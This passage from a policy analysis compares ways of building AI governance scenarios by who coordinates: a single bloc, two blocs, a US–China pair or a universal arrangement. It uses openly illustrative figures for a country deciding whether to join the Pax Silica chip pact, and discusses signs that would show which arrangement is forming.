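|---|---|---|---|
| Strength only | Weak or strong (2) | 64 | 60 |
| Strength and membership | Weak or strong, and bloc or inclusive (4) | 128 | 84 |
| Both powers bound | Yes or no (2) | 64 | 60 |
| List of types | None, one bloc, two blocs, US–China pair, universal (5) | 160 | 90 |

The last column shows how many consistency checks between outcomes on different axes GO-Science's 2023 method would need. If the same proportion of combinations survived as in 2023 (13 of 32), experts would choose from 26 under either two-value design, 52 with a separate membership axis and 65 with the list of types.

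Experts could add an axis for who coordinates and still choose only five scenarios, so readers would not face a longer document. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, started with 2⁹ = 512 combinations and published ten endings. The larger drawback is that if experts use two of the five scenarios to contrast a bloc with a universal arrangement, they have fewer left for other contrasts, such as high versus low unemployment.

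Planners can cut the 128 combinations to 96 by ignoring membership where coordination is weak. Members of a weak bloc mostly exchange views, as do members of a weak universal forum, so planners can treat the two as one case.

Each design also leaves something out. An axis from bloc to inclusive has no good place for a deal between the United States and China, which includes the rival but excludes everyone else. It also does not show whether an allied bloc faces a second bloc. The list of types solves both problems but does not show the depth of coordination, since "one bloc" could mean binding tests or a statement of intent. Types have no natural order, so GO-Science could not score them from 1 to 5 or put them on its charts.

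### One decision under each design

A middle-sized country with nickel mines and no frontier AI developers might consider joining Pax Silica, which the Philippines joined in April 2026. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected members to benefit from advanced chips, American AI technology and relief from some export controls. It also expected new supply routes to raise the cost of chipmaking and data centres, and a wider divide with China to make regulation more fragmented.

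These benefits are not guaranteed. The Elcano Royal Institute describes the pact as a signal to the rest of the world and says it introduces no new semiconductor policies. The value of joining therefore depends on what the United States, China and the other members do next. The table assigns invented amounts, in billions of dollars a year, to five possible situations in 2030.

| Situation in 2030 | What joining means | Gain | Cost | Net |
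|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The pact produces statements and a few projects | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| One bloc | Members get chips first, and China has no group that can retaliate effectively | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Two blocs | Members get chips first but lose Chinese investment and customers | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| US–China pair | The two powers settle chip supply directly, so the pact matters less | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
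| Universal | Any country that accepts common tests can buy chips | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Joining loses money only if a second bloc forms. Whether officials learn this from their scenarios depends on the design.

| Design | Scenario | Net value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Strength only | Weak | +0.3 |
| | Strong | Between −1.0 and +2.0 |
| Strength and membership | Weak | About +0.3 |
| | Strong bloc | −1.0 or +2.0 |
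| | Strong and inclusive | 0.0 or +0.5 |
| Both powers bound | No | Between −1.0 and +2.0 |
| | Yes | 0.0 or +0.5 |
| List of types | One scenario for each type | A single value for each |

A planner who varies only the strength of coordination has to choose one story for "strong". Joining earns the country $2 billion a year if that story is about a single successful bloc, and nothing if it is about a universal arrangement. Joining is safe in both cases, so ministers never consider how they would respond if China retaliated. If the planner wrote about two blocs instead, joining would look like a bad idea.

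Adding membership as an axis shows that the decision matters little under strong inclusive coordination. But it still groups one bloc and two blocs into a single scenario, where the possible results differ most. An axis for whether rules bind both powers has the same defect and also puts the absence of coordination in that scenario. For this country, only the list of types reliably shows the loss.

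A yes-or-no axis is still better than the list for some purposes. For the British laboratory that would check untested foreign models, the officials mainly need to know whether American and Chinese developers have to pass the same tests. The axis shows this with two values instead of the list's five.

Even the list can be too coarse. In GO-Science's "Take-Off", the American government keeps the best AI systems for itself, then gives the Five Eyes countries limited access several months before the public. A member of Pax Silica outside the Five Eyes would have to wait for the public release. Officials planning for that future would need to know which allied group controls what they want.

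The country also has more choices than joining or staying out. Estonia is an observer, and Startmag's *All about Pax Silica* reports that Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement without becoming a signatory. A country that wants strict AI tests might also sign the supply pact but not the separate AI declaration, which favors light regulation.

With the illustrative amounts above, the best plan is probably to join while the pact is non-binding, keep Chinese investors where possible, and reconsider if a second bloc begins to form. Officials using the single-axis scenarios would have no reason to include the last step.

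The fourth premise therefore holds for scenarios that foreign, trade and security ministries use, but it is doubtful for a general set because most readers would not need the extra complexity. GO-Science could get much of the benefit by giving "Augmented Growth" two endings, one in which the safety standards remain an allied project and one in which China accepts them too. Its other four scenarios describe little deep coordination, so splitting them would add less.

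### When membership changes over time

A fixed category can also mislead. Suppose an allied group adopts binding tests in 2027 and China joins in 2030. A planner who records only the final year would classify this future as universal, the same as one in which every state negotiated the tests together from the start.

The two futures differ for the country considering Pax Silica. Joining at the beginning would earn it $6 billion, at $2 billion a year, if one bloc lasted for three years before the arrangement became universal, but nothing if the arrangement had been universal throughout. The history could also affect the rules, since a state that joins late may have to accept tests the allies wrote without it.

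Recording the type at two dates would solve this in principle, but five types at each date give 25 paths. Writers can avoid most of them by letting several scenarios share a beginning. The Centre for Future Generations uses the same opening for related scenarios until an event separates them. For example, allies could adopt binding tests in a shared opening. In one ending, a serious accident leads China to accept those tests, and in another, China and its partners write incompatible ones.

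*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* goes further and draws its scenarios as a tree, with possible routes from one to another. For instance, the United States could halt dangerous development at home and use its lead to negotiate an international halt. The domestic halt would cost American companies a great deal, so it would also give other governments evidence that Washington took the danger seriously. The main point of this strategy is to change who takes part, and a single label for 2030 would hide that change.

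Different kinds of membership can also coexist. In one ending from the Centre for Future Generations, hackers use an open-weight model to launch a wave of cyberattacks. NATO expands a centre for cyber defence, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. The United States, the EU and China pass harmonised laws against publishing the weights of very large models, but mostly Western countries attend the next AI summit. This world has an allied bloc for cyber defence and an inclusive arrangement for open-weight models.

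A planner who gave this world a single type would leave out half of what happened in it. Assigning a type to each task, such as chip supply, model testing or incident warnings, would be more accurate. That multiplies the work again, so it makes sense only for the one or two tasks that the policy depends on, chiefly chip supply for the country with nickel mines.

### Signs that would tell the types apart

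Scenarios are more useful if officials can recognise which one is coming true. GO-Science advises them to ask what they would need to measure to know whether they were moving towards a given future. The best signs of who coordinates are duties and refusals, because both require governments to give something up.

| Type | What an observer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| None | Groups publish guidance and declarations that oblige no member to act |
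| One bloc | Allies enforce a common list of restricted goods or require one another's tests by law, and no Chinese-led group does anything comparable |
| Two blocs | Two groups enforce incompatible tests or supply rules, and countries lose access for belonging to the other side |
| US–China pair | The two governments accept a written duty, such as a threshold for reporting incidents, and other states cannot join |
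| Universal | American and Chinese developers face the same tests, and any state can join on published terms |

By early December 2026, none of the signs for the last four types had clearly appeared, so "None" was the closest description of the formal arrangements. American controls already kept many advanced chips from Chinese developers, but those controls count as an allied bloc only if other suppliers enforce them too.

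Membership totals are a poor guide because a pact could double in size again without changing type. According to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), by the American technology think tank ITIF, the pact grew from 7 signatories to 25 between December 2025 and August 2026, but its members took on no binding duties and China came no closer to joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the initiative as a way to improve coordination among "trusted allies and partners". That phrase would be stronger evidence of a bloc if European customs officers began stopping shipments because another member had restricted them.

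Kazakhstan is a useful test of whether two blocs are forming, because it belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. If it keeps both memberships and can still buy advanced chips, the two groups are probably not acting as rival blocs. If Washington or Beijing makes it leave one, or quietly withholds chips or investment until it does, the groups are probably acting as rivals. Quiet pressure would be harder to detect than an expulsion, so observers would also need to look for delayed licences and cancelled projects.

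Some signs of a US–China arrangement could also stay secret, since the two governments might exchange incident warnings for months without telling anyone. Outsiders could instead look for the domestic changes this exchange would need, such as a law in each country requiring developers to report serious incidents quickly. To tell a bilateral arrangement from the beginning of a universal one, they could watch how the two governments respond when a third asks for the same warnings.
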